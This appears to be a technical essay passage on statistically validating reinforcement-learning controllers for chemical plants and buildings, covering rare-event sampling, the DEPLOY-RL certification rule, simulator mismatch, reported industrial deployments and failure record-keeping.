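*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure, which a reliability claim requires.

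Random sampling draws each episode from the operating domain and counts the failures. It doesn't require knowing where the failures are, and the Clopper–Pearson bound applies directly, but it takes a lot of computing time when failures are rare. *Process Accident Prediction Using Transition-Path Sampling* (2016) gives the example of an accident that happens once in five years. Estimating its rate to within about 10% requires seeing 100 such accidents, which means simulating 500 years of operation. At a tenth of a second per simulated minute, that takes one processor ten months.

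Importance sampling makes the suspected conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of conditions x in the operating domain and q(x) their probability in the test, the estimate from N episodes is

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ wᵢFᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Fᵢ is 1 if episode i fails and 0 if it does not. The weight wᵢ makes a failure count for less if the test made its conditions more common.

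Suppose warm water and strong feed coincide in one episode in 1,000, and the policy fails in half of those episodes and in no others, so its failure probability is 0.05%. A thousand random episodes would probably contain no failure. The engineer instead draws 500 episodes from the ordinary domain and 500 in which the two conditions coincide. The coincidence is about 500 times as common in this sample as in the domain, so each episode with the coincidence has a weight of 0.002, and every other episode has a weight of 2. About 250 episodes fail, and the estimate is 250 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.05%, with a standard error of about 5% of that value. Random sampling would need about 670,000 episodes for the same precision.

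This saving applies only to the failure the engineer already suspected. If the policy also has an unknown fault that appears in ordinary conditions, only the 500 ordinary episodes can reveal it. Even 500 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 0.6%. An engineer who ran no ordinary episodes would get an answer that looks equally precise but offers no protection against such a fault.

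Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that takes this into account. They always draw a share 1 − α of the episodes from the ordinary domain, so that no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the true failure probability is then at most

p̂ + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

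V is the variance of the weighted results. The last term depends on the largest possible weight, whether or not an episode with that weight failed. In the reactor example, it dominates until the test is very large:

| Episodes | 95% upper bound, random sampling | 95% upper bound, importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% (no failures) | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.063% (50 failures) | 0.068% |
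| 1,000,000 | 0.054% (500 failures) | 0.052% |

So importance sampling gives a good estimate after relatively few episodes but needs many more to give a good guarantee. Dietrich and colleagues found a modest gain in the harder of their own tests, a simulated four-rotor aircraft with a failure probability of about 1.37%. After a million episodes, their bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random sampling. The benefit was smaller because the region where they expected failures did not include all of them. On a simpler car-braking problem, their bound approached the true value much faster than the one from random sampling.

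Multilevel splitting suits failures that develop in stages. To estimate how often the tank goes from 80 to 90 °C in one episode, the engineer estimates how often it reaches 82 °C, restarts many simulations from the moments when it did, counts how many reach 84 °C, and repeats this in 2 °C steps up to 90 °C. If one run in ten gets from each level to the next, the probability of completing all five steps is 1 in 100,000, but the engineer only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten.

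Sudarshan, Seider and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Rare Safety and Reliability Events Using Forward-Flux Sampling*, applied a method of this type to a simulated stirred tank with a heat-producing reaction and a randomly varying feed. The tank normally ran at around 800 K but could drop into a cold state in which little reacted. They set the temperature levels at 650, 580, 510, 440 and 370 K. Where direct simulation was practical, the two methods agreed to within about 20%. In the most stable setting, direct simulation took too long, while the staged method gave a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per minute. Even that rate means one failure every 23 days, which is 180 times the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The same group later studied a more complex polystyrene reactor in *Path-Sampling and Machine Learning for Rare Abnormal Events*.

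Splitting would help less with a policy that holds the tank at exactly 80 °C until two conditions coincide and then closes the valve. The temperature passes 82 and 84 °C only after the valve has closed, so restarting simulations from those levels does not help find those conditions.

### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for disturbances that make the controller fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a second learning program that chooses the disturbances at each step. Its reward depends on how likely those disturbances are and whether the system fails. For the stirred tank, it might choose the changes in water temperature, feed concentration and instrument noise. It would learn to avoid very unlikely disturbances, such as water that warms by 15 °C in a minute, if a more ordinary sequence also overheats the tank.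 *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports the method's use on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. The search found several categories of near-collision, and the results contributed to the certification case for the system.

The search produces a plausible path to failure, which engineers can study and correct. It does not give the probability of failure, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that end badly. Any single sequence of 1,440 one-minute disturbances is extremely improbable. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such searches also tend to settle on one failure and leave the others unexplored. A search that finds no failures is encouraging, but no formula like 3/n can turn that result into a bound on the failure probability,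 because the search did not draw its episodes from the operating domain.

Boundary search looks for the conditions at which the policy starts to fail. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the episodes run so far to predict the score under untested conditions and the uncertainty of each prediction. The next episode is run where the predicted score is close to the pass mark or the uncertainty is large. After a few hundred episodes the engineer has a map showing, for example, that the policy can handle six minutes of dead time or 3% stiction but not both together. Weighting the map by how often each condition occurs gives a failure probability, but errors in the map cause errors in that probability. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses this method, and also finds individual failures and the most likely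 failure.

| Method | What it produces | Failure probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Failures in their natural proportions | Yes, with an exact bound |
| Importance sampling | Many failures of a suspected kind | Yes, after weighting |
| Multilevel splitting | Frequencies of successive stages | Yes, if failure develops in stages |
| Adaptive stress testing | A likely path to failure | No |
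| Boundary search | A map of safe and failing conditions | Only as good as the map |

Searching for failures can help estimate their probability by showing where to concentrate importance sampling. Learned controllers offer a shortcut that PID loops don't, because earlier, worse copies of the policy can be saved during training. Corso and colleagues describe a method that uses these saved copies. The copies fail more often than the finished policy but in related ways, so testing them shows where to look with fewer simulations.

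### DEPLOY-RL: approve, reject or abstain

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, IJCAI, 2026) combines boundary search with a statistical approval rule and tests the method on process plants. Its operating domain, which it calls a deployment contract, draws 70% of scenarios from normal conditions and 30% from stressed ones.

Each simulated episode gets a score:

score = 1 − (0.5·v + 0.3·CVaR + 0.2·t/H)

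Here v is the rate at which the policy violates limits, CVaR measures the worst 5% of outcomes, t is the time the process takes to recover and H is the length of the episode. An episode fails if its score is below 0.8.

A Gaussian process then learns how the score depends on the stress conditions, starting from 50 episodes and adding up to 200. Like other boundary searches, the search favours new episodes with conditions near the pass mark or with high uncertainty. It also adds a bonus for conditions that are common in the contract, on the assumption that an error in the map matters only where the plant is likely to operate. But with the published settings, the bonus can reach 10, while nearness and uncertainty together can contribute at most 2, so the search may spend many episodes on common conditions far from any boundary.

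A small neural network, the certifier, turns a summary of the map into a predicted risk between 0 and 1. Jang and colleagues trained it on 200 policies and calibrated it on about 500 others, which came from 18 combinations of training settings with 28 random seeds each. They ran each calibration policy on fresh scenarios from the contract and labelled it unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of them.

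Conformal calibration uses these known answers to add a safety margin to the certifier's predictions. A safe policy gets an error of zero. An unsafe one gets 1 minus its predicted risk, so a predicted risk of 0.97 gives an error of 0.03. The margin is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors, which covers at least 90% of them. The rule approves a new policy if its predicted risk plus the margin is at most 0.05, and rejects it if the predicted risk alone is above 0.05. Otherwise, the rule abstains and the plant uses a PID or MPC controller instead. With a margin of 0.03, a predicted risk of 0.01 leads to approval, 0.04 to abstention and 0.2 to rejection.

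The rule can approve a policy only if the margin is no more than 0.05, so fewer than 50 of the 500 calibration policies may have an error above 0.05. The certifier therefore has to assign a risk of at least 0.95 to almost every unsafe policy, including one that fails in only 6% of scenarios. Its output makes sense as the probability that a policy is unsafe, but not as the share of scenarios in which the policy fails. The 5% figure is thus used as two different limits, one on the share of failing scenarios and one on the certifier's output.

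Jang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated plants. One is a private model of a paper machine with 18 sensors and eight-hour episodes. The policy has to keep the paper's weight per unit area within 2% of target and its moisture within 1.5%. The other is the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a whole chemical plant, with 21 built-in disturbances and 48-hour episodes. Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher note in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023) that earlier learned controllers had difficulty matching conventional control on the Tennessee Eastman process.

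Of the policies that DEPLOY-RL approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best of 14 alternatives, an ensemble of neural networks. DEPLOY-RL's rate was 3.7% for the papermaking plant and 5.1% for Tennessee Eastman. It reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies and abstained on the rest, and its boundary search took an average of 152 episodes per policy. When Jang and colleagues adjusted every method to decide on 85% of policies, DEPLOY-RL's rate was 4.8%, and the best alternative was an ordinary boundary search at 7.2%. DEPLOY-RL's advantage was therefore a reduction of a third, compared with almost a half before the adjustment. Abstaining contributed most to DEPLOY-RL's low rate, which rose to 16.4% without it.

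### How much the approval guarantees

The guarantee limits the probability that a policy is both unsafe and approved to 10%. A buyer is more likely to ask what share of approved policies are unsafe, which can be much higher. If suppliers submit 1,000 policies and the rule approves 400, the guarantee allows 100 of those 400, or 25%, to be unsafe. The measured 4.4% refers to approved policies, but it is a test result rather than a guaranteed limit.

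The guarantee also assumes that the new policy is exchangeable with the calibration policies, meaning that it could equally well have been any one of them. This holds for a policy from the same training program with a new random seed. It doesn't hold for the policies a plant would normally buy, which the supplier has picked as the best of fifty, retrained on their failures or trained with a different algorithm. When Jang and colleagues used a certifier from one plant on the other, unsafe approvals rose to between 12% and 15%.

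This definition of "safe" is also weak, because it allows a policy to fail in 5% of scenarios. With eight-hour episodes, that is about 55 failed episodes a year, if the plant's conditions match the contract. The label is also uncertain. With 500 scenarios per policy, the minimum Jang and colleagues recommend, a policy with a true failure rate of 6% has about a 20% chance of being labelled safe.

The paper machine's limits concern product quality, so breaking them would be a performance failure in the terms used for the stirred tank. A controller could also pass despite a dangerous failure. If v is the share of minutes outside limits, one minute above 95 °C in an eight-hour episode lowers the score by only 0.001 through that term. The recovery term can lower the score by at most 0.2, so a process that never recovered would still pass if it lost no other points. For a reactor, any demand on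 the trip should count as a failure regardless of the score.

The figure of 152 episodes excludes preparation. If each of the 200 training and 500 calibration policies needs a search and 500 labelled scenarios, the plant has to train 700 policies and simulate about 456,000 episodes before it can judge the first new one. That may be worthwhile for a company that approves hundreds of policies. A plant that wants to check one policy has a simpler option, which is not among the 14 alternatives. It can run 152 random scenarios from the contract and accept the policy if no more than two fail. Passing shows with 95% confidence that the policy's failure probability is below 5%, without any assumption about other policies. However, this test rejects many good policies. One that fails in 2% of scenarios has only a 41% chance of passing. DEPLOY-RL may well reject fewer of them, but nobody has published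 the comparison.

Jang and colleagues also tested what happens when real conditions differ from the contract. The share of approvals that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch, and to 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Regular recalibration on the new conditions reduced the last figure to 9.2%. This may be the paper's most useful result for a plant whose feed and equipment change over the years, because it shows how much an outdated specification can increase unsafe approvals.

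### When the simulator differs from the plant

A mismatch in the contract means that the engineers chose the wrong mixture of conditions. The simulator can also respond wrongly to the right conditions, and Jang and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator. Bloor and colleagues, in their survey of process engineering, distinguish uncertainty within a known model from doubt about whether the model has the right structure. Engineers can deal with the first by varying the simulator's parameters, such as the rate at which heat passes through the jacket wall. But if the equations leave out a second reaction that starts at 88 °C, varying the parameters will not produce it.

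A modest error in one simulator parameter can matter far more near the limit than in normal operation. Suppose the stirred tank normally runs at 80 °C with its jacket at 60 °C, and fully opening the valve can bring the jacket down to 40 °C. If the reaction doubles its speed every 10 °C, full cooling can stop a temperature rise at any point up to about 94 °C. Now suppose that deposits on the jacket wall reduce heat transfer by 20% and the simulator does not include them. In normal operation, the jacket just has to run at 55 °C instead of 60 °C, but full cooling can now stop a temperature rise only up to 90 °C. A policy that lets the tank reach 91 °C and then recovers in the simulator would lose control of it in the plant.

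Jang and colleagues checked their papermaking model against production records that they had not used to build it. They compared how widely each variable spreads, how long a deviation lasts, and how the process responds to a sudden change in an input. These checks are sensible, and on the stirred tank, comparing jacket temperatures would reveal the deposits. But they give no figures for how close the match was, and outsiders cannot repeat the check because the model is private. A public substitute reproduces 87% of the behaviour of the private model's safety boundary.

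Production records also come mostly from normal operation. If a PID loop has held the tank between 78 and 82 °C for years, the records contain almost no data from outside that band, but the failure count is meaningful only if the simulator is also accurate at 90 °C. Data from outside the band are most likely to come from old upsets, start-ups and shutdowns, so these periods should get more weight in the comparison than their share of the hours. Where no data exist, engineers can repeat the stress test with several versions of the simulator, each with different plausible values for heat transfer, reaction speed and dead time, and base the claim on the worst result.

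Jang and colleagues also recommend a period in shadow mode, in which the policy receives live readings and calculates valve positions but does not move the valves. This shows whether the plant's readings resemble those in the simulator and whether any of the calculated positions are strange. It can't show how the tank would have responded to those positions, because another controller is holding the temperature.

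### What the public test beds leave out

Most researchers have no plant data and use public simulations, which are simpler than a plant in ways that affect reliability. In the PC-Gym benchmarks of Bloor and colleagues, measurement noise is the only source of uncertainty. Users can add disturbances, such as the jumps in feed temperature, but must specify them. The policy for the stirred tank sets the temperature of the cooling water directly, so the simulation leaves out sticking valves and the delay before colder water arrives. The policy also receives the concentration in the tank at every step, about every 25 seconds, which is faster than many real plants can measure it. The standard benchmark for this tank partly covers one of the six conditions in the table for the reactor and omits the other five.

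The tests are also short. Bloor and colleagues penalised a policy for letting the tank's temperature leave a band from 321 to 327 K, and reported that the probability of a violation fell from 7.3% to 0.03%. They define this probability as the share of episodes with a violation, but they ran only 50 episodes, so the smallest share above zero would be 2%. The figure fits a share of time steps better, since 50 episodes of 60 steps make 3,000 steps and one violation in 3,000 is 0.03%. If so, one episode in 50 broke the limit, and the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation is about 9% per 25-minute episode.

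The Tennessee Eastman process comes much closer to a real plant, with many interacting loops and a long list of faults, including sticking valves. Jang and colleagues count 52 measured variables, and Abbas and colleagues count 41 measurements and 12 variables to adjust. But the benchmark does not specify how often each of its 21 disturbances would occur. A tester can test whether a policy survives a given disturbance, or what share of a chosen mixture it survives, but needs frequencies from an operating plant to convert those results into failures per hour.

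## What operation in real plants has shown

A few learned controllers have run in working plants and buildings, where they have to handle real weather, feeds and equipment rather than an engineer's assumptions about them. The companies involved have mostly reported savings in energy and materials. A trial of a few weeks can be long enough to measure a saving but much too short to show reliability.

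### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The longest record comes from a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by JSR until April 2022 and now by ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene by separating it from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article reports on a 2026 talk by an ENEOS manager, and Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the controller, sponsored the coverage.

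The learned controller moves both valves directly, with no PID loop between it and the column. Yokogawa trained it in a simulator of the plant using FKDPP, an algorithm the company had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers checked the trained controller against past records and live readings. For six months it only made recommendations, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. When it began controlling the valves, fixed rules limited its moves, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

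Yokogawa (2022) reported that the controller ran without a break for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and that the product met its specification. The announcement described human intervention as "basically" unnecessary, but Control Global later stated that there were no manual takeovers.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators who phone first may be slower to intervene than they would be in ordinary service, so the absence of takeovers may make the controller look more reliable than it was. But the controller kept running when experienced people were uneasy, and the product was still good. The times of those calls and the column levels that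 followed would help an outsider judge which interpretation is right.

After a maintenance shutdown, a new version of the controller went into service in April 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced its official adoption the following March. Over that year, the outside temperature had varied by about 40 °C and the companies had observed "no problems". According to the announcement, the same model could also remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. This seems to conflict with the introduction of a new version in April 2022, unless the announcement refers to a later shutdown. If the policy did change that April, the 840 hours were run by the previous version. According to Control Global, the controller has been in service for more than four years "without model-related problems". The plant's staff put its reliability at 100%, though they were also building another version to hold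 the level within about 2% of target instead of 5%.

Steam use reportedly fell by 40% compared with manual control. A footnote limits the comparison to steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole column may be smaller. The figure also does not show that reinforcement learning beats a well-tuned PID loop or MPC. ENEOS chose a task that conventional automation had not managed and left the working loops alone. That choice fits Badgwell and Bartusiak's view, in *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications*, that the technology is unlikely to replace PID or MPC but could be useful around them.

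### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several controllers trained with the same algorithm were jointly running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. In such a unit, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam drives them out so that the plant can reuse the solution. Yokogawa again trained the controllers in a simulator. It introduced them in three phases and kept the existing control system's safety functions.

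In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15% and power use by around 5%, with steadier operation and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. A detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement does not specify which valves or setpoints the controllers move, how long they had been running, or what period the results were compared with. If the unit needed, for example, 8% more steam in summer than in winter, comparing a winter trial with the previous summer would on its own produce about half to three-quarters of the reported steam saving.

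The fall in manual intervention is the closest thing to evidence of reliability, but no figure is given for it. A drop from 40 interventions a month to 10, for example, would be significant but would still leave 120 a year. Under the definition proposed for the stirred tank, each of those 120 would count as a dangerous failure unless a replay ruled it out.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

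Google's first system for cooling data centres cut the cooling bill by 40%, according to Evans and Gao's *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016). The system only made recommendations, and managers decided whether to follow each one (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018). The managers found this too much work, and by 2018 a successor was controlling the cooling directly.

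*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts the energy use and temperatures that would result from possible actions, discards those whose predicted effects are too uncertain, and sends the best remaining action to the site. The local control system checks that action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI system violates a safety constraint, control switches automatically to a neutral state, and operators can take over at any time. Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later.

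Direct control saved less than advice reportedly had, although the two figures may have different baselines. Gamble and Gao had restricted the system to a narrower operating range for safety. Making a controller more dependable can reduce its savings, which is another reason not to judge reliability by savings. They call the system safe and dependable but do not count how often it fell back to the neutral state.

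*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the published description would also fit predictive control. That doubt is reasonable if one considers only the 2018 announcement. However, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. This paper, from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, gives much more detail than any of the announcements.

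A reinforcement-learning controller was tested on two chiller plants, one serving a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It chose settings such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps, and ordinary controls carried them out. It learned from the plants' own records because there was no accurate simulator. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings and discarded any it predicted would break one of 24 limits on temperatures and other readings. It then usually picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use. In one decision in 20, or about 14 times a day, it instead experimented with a promising but uncertain action.

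Each trial lasted three months, with the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller running the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues tuned the rule-based controller beforehand and compared only hours with similar outside temperatures and cooling loads. The savings were 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building, but they were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity. This is the best evidence of benefit from any installation covered here, because the design accounts for the weather, the load and the possibility of a badly tuned baseline.

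The paper also compares how well the two controllers stayed within the limits. In one of the trials, the learned controller did so most of the time, at a rate comparable to the rule-based one. This rate is useful, but it doesn't show how many failures there were. The system also handed control back to the rules automatically if it exceeded a limit by too much or could find no permitted action, and staff could switch it off. Luo and colleagues mention these hand-backs but don't count them. If one happened during an excursion, the rest of that excursion may have been counted against the rule-based controller. They also left the first two hours after each handover out of the energy comparison, to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. A failure count would need those hours, because a handover can itself go wrong.

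The record is even harder to use because the controller retrained daily on the latest data, so each version ran for about a day. At 95% confidence, a day without failures is still consistent with a rate of up to three failures per day. The three months of operation are evidence about the training procedure and the people supervising it, who also fixed software and relaxed limits during that time, but they provide little evidence about any one policy.

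One of the controller's energy-saving strategies also introduced a possible failure. The chilled-water supply had an upper limit of 45 °F, but a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the supply pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave water at 45 °F and saved energy. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2 °F too warm until the controller relearned the relationship.

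### A water tank at Honeywell

The physical experiment mentioned earlier, in which a learned tuner outperformed a commercial one, took place in a Honeywell laboratory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) used a pump to hold the water level in a tank that drained into another below it. The learning software adjusted the PID settings of the level controller, which sent a target flow to a second PID loop on the pump. The software was not trained in a simulator. In each episode, it changed the target level, recorded the response for about four minutes and updated the settings. Performance stopped improving after roughly ten episodes. If tracking became too poor, the software could restore stored PID settings known to be stable.

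Averaged over three training runs, the total tracking error was 18% lower than with a standard tuning formula and 27% lower than with Honeywell's own auto-tuner. Honeywell helped to fund the work, but the result did not favour its existing product. Lawrence and colleagues also repeated the tests with the tank's outflow valve half closed, and again with the pump's flow controller badly tuned. Averaged over all the conditions, the three main learned settings still had lower error. But the choice of reward mattered, as one run that penalised squared error overshot the target by an average of 48%, compared with 7 to 11% for the main three.

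Each set of gains went through 48 minutes of these tests. Without a failure, that would allow almost four failures an hour, so as an operating record it is nearly worthless. The experiment provides another kind of evidence, because its end product is an ordinary PID controller that engineers can analyse. Lawrence and colleagues calculated the maximum sensitivity, Ms, which is the largest factor by which the loop amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. From Ms follows a guaranteed minimum for the gain margin:

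gain margin ≥ Ms/(Ms − 1) = 1.32/0.32 = 4.1

According to the fitted model, the tank could respond four times as strongly before the loop became unstable. The corresponding factor is 5.0 for the tuning formula and 3.4 for the auto-tuner. This calculation covers only the final settings and depends on the model's accuracy, but it can be done without running the controller. No equally simple calculation exists for a neural network that moves the valve itself.

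### Models that only advise

Many recent installations advise operators instead of controlling the plant. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models that Evonik Oxeno announced in November 2026 for its sites in Marl and Antwerp. The models draw on more than a million simulations to suggest operating conditions, which operators review before making changes. In a column that separates 1-butene, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on such a model. The 40% reduction in Yokkaichi was much larger, but the difference does not measure the value of direct control because the columns, the baselines and the steam counted all differ.

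Honeywell has two projects of this kind. At the Dangote refinery in Nigeria, its platform is meant to help engineers assess possible adjustments. Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* gives a preliminary estimate, made before deployment, of more than $60 million a year in benefits. At a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas, a pilot system forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. To judge its reliability, an operator would also need to know how many events it missed and how many false warnings it gave.

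A bad recommendation reaches the process only if someone accepts it, which does happen. If HSE's typical figure of one operator error in ten applies here, and a model makes ten dangerous recommendations a year, operators will carry out one of them on average. Evonik is working on sending results to the control system automatically. Once it does, the models' good record under human review will no longer apply to how they are used.

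Using a controller as an adviser produces evidence with little extra work, because the recommendations that operators reject show engineers where to look for faults. If the controller in Yokkaichi made a recommendation every 15 minutes during its six months as an adviser, operators judged about 17,500 of them. Engineers could replay each rejected recommendation in the simulator to find out whether the operator or the controller was right.

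### What the running time allows

Suppose, generously, that the column in Yokkaichi has never had a dangerous failure while the policy was in charge. The bound of 3.0/T for T failure-free hours then gives:

| Failure-free operation | Hours | 95% upper bound, failures per year |
|---|---|---|
| The 35-day test | 840 | 31 |
| One year | 8,760 | 3.0 |
| Four years, same policy | 35,040 | 0.75 |
| Needed to show 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 0.09 |

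These are upper bounds on the controller's failure rate, not estimates of it. Controller B from the earlier example has a 93% chance of running for 35 days without a failure but only a 5% chance of running for four years without one, so a clean four-year record would be good evidence that a controller is better than B. Meeting HSE's figure would still require a clean record more than eight times as long.

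The four-year row also assumes that one policy controls the plant the whole time without retraining, since retraining restarts the count. If operators switch to manual control whenever there is a storm or unusual feed, the remaining hours test the policy only in easy conditions. The 35 days were all in January and February, so they could not have revealed a fault that occurs only in hot weather.

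The term "model-related problems" is also ambiguous, because the owner has to decide which problems the model caused. When a level swings because a valve sticks and the policy responds badly, one engineer may blame the valve and another the policy.

### What the companies leave out

The published accounts of these four installations come from the companies that built or use them, and the gaps are much the same in each:

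| | Yokkaichi | Fadhili | Google data centres | Two buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | None in 35 days; no later count | Fewer, no count | No count | Some, no count |
| Hours out of service | Not given | Not given | Not given | One pause, length not given |
| Trips | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Retraining | New version in April 2022; no full list | Not given | Not given | Daily |
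| Comparison | Manual control, no dates | Not given | Past performance, no dates | Alternate days |

The published record is also incomplete because companies announce successful launches far more readily than they announce switching a controller off. Suppose 20 plants each try a controller that fails once a year on average. After a year, about seven will have had no failure, by luck. If only those seven publish, readers will see seven plant-years without a failure and calculate an upper bound of 0.4 failures a year, well below the true rate of one.

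### A minimum record

An outsider could estimate a failure rate from a page or two, provided that it contained:

- the definition of a dangerous failure and the operating domain, both fixed in advance
- for each version of the policy, its dates of service and its hours in control inside the domain
- every dangerous failure, trip and takeover, with the date, the cause and the result of any replay
- the hours when the policy was not in control, with the reason
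- changes to the policy's limits, the instruments and the equipment
- the same counts for the previous controller or the operators, over at least a full year

For the stirred tank, an invented first year might look like this:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in control inside the domain | 3,100 | 4,900 |
| Limit violations that count as dangerous | 1 | 0 |
| Takeovers | 5 | 2 |
| Takeovers that a replay could not clear | 1 | 0 |
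| Dangerous failures in total | 2 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound, failures per year | 18 | 5.4 |

A press release could truthfully describe the same year as 8,000 hours of autonomous operation. The record also helps readers avoid concluding that version 2 has solved the problem, because even if both versions were equally good, there would be a 15% chance that both failures fell in version 1's hours. The counts for the previous controller similarly help readers judge whether the policy is an improvement. If the PID loop caused six trips in three years and the policy none in its first year, a policy no better than the PID loop would have had a 14% chance of doing as well.

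Some plants could not produce such a record today. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* reports that this Romanian refinery used to keep its alarm and event logs for only four or five days and had more than two million alarms a month, or about 46 a minute. The article does not mention any use of learned control there. New software has cut the alarms to under 50,000 a month and extended the logs to nearly two months, which is still too short for a yearly count unless somebody copies out the relevant events as they occur.

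### Reasons for keeping quiet

Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the record described above, including the number of takeovers. The record consists of hours, dates and counts, and a company could describe causes in general terms ("sensor fault", "feed outside range"). It leaves out steam use, yields and feed compositions. Companies have good reason to keep those secret, because a competitor could use them to work out what a plant's product costs to make.

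Liability is a more serious obstacle. A list of dangerous failures could interest a regulator, an insurer or an injured worker's lawyers, even if the trip worked every time. Details of limits and interlocks might also help an attacker. An independent body would reduce both problems by collecting the records and publishing totals without naming plants, although with so few installations the plants would be easy to guess.

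A supplier that published honest records would also be at a disadvantage for as long as its competitors published none. Readers might count every takeover as a failure, although many would be harmless. Even a perfect record can look poor when converted into an upper bound on the failure rate, because a controller that has not failed may still have a bound of 31 failures a year. No supplier has much reason to go first, so the pressure probably has to come from buyers. A plant considering a learned controller can ask for the record under a confidentiality agreement and make it a condition of purchase. The record should cover every installation the supplier has attempted, including those where the customer went back to PID.

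## Faults, changes in the plant and fallback controllers

A policy's failure record describes the plant as it was while the policy was running it. Over several years, thermometers drift, valves begin to stick, deposits build up in the cooling jacket and the feed changes. A frozen policy does not adapt, so its failure rate changes with the plant. The owner can retrain the policy, keep a simpler controller ready to take over, or do both, but each approach can fail in its own way.

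### Seven faults in the stirred tank

Engineers often study such problems with a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which traces the effects of one fault at a time. The example below assumes that the policy receives only current readings and keeps no running total of past errors.

| Fault | Policy's response | PID loop's response | How to detect it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads 3 °C low | Holds the tank near 83 °C | Same | Second thermometer | Less time to react; dangerous if the error reaches 10 °C |
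| Thermometer stuck at 79 °C | Holds one valve opening | Closes the valve over three hours | Reading shows no noise | Tank drifts away from 80 °C or overheats |
| Valve sticks by 3% of travel | Depends on training | Usually oscillates | Valve position differs from command | Poor product, more wear |
| Valve stuck completely | No effect | No effect, and the integral term keeps growing | Same | Only the trip can act |
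| Jacket fouls | Runs hot or loses control | Opens the valve further | Valve opening rises at the same load | No cooling in reserve |
| Dead time exceeds 6 minutes | Overcorrects | Same | Timed response to a valve movement | Growing temperature swings |
| Feed 8% too strong | Unknown, outside training | Opens the valve once the tank warms | Feed analysis | Faster heating |

Neither controller can correct for a biased thermometer, because both control the measured temperature rather than the tank's actual temperature. If the thermometer reads 10 °C low, the operator's screen shows a steady 80 °C while the tank is at its 90 °C limit.

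If the reading sticks at 79 °C, the PID loop is more dangerous than the policy. With the tuning given earlier, its proportional term closes the valve by 5 percentage points and its integral term by another 0.2 points a minute, so a valve that started 40% open is shut after 175 minutes. The policy receives the same readings every minute, so it holds the valve at the same opening. But the tank will not stay at 80 °C for long at a fixed opening, because heat production rises faster with temperature than cooling does.

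*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a stirred tank in which a PID controller gradually opens the cooling valve as fouling builds up. This keeps the temperature steady, so anyone who doesn't check the valve will miss the fouling. Once the valve is fully open, the only remedy left is to reduce the feed.

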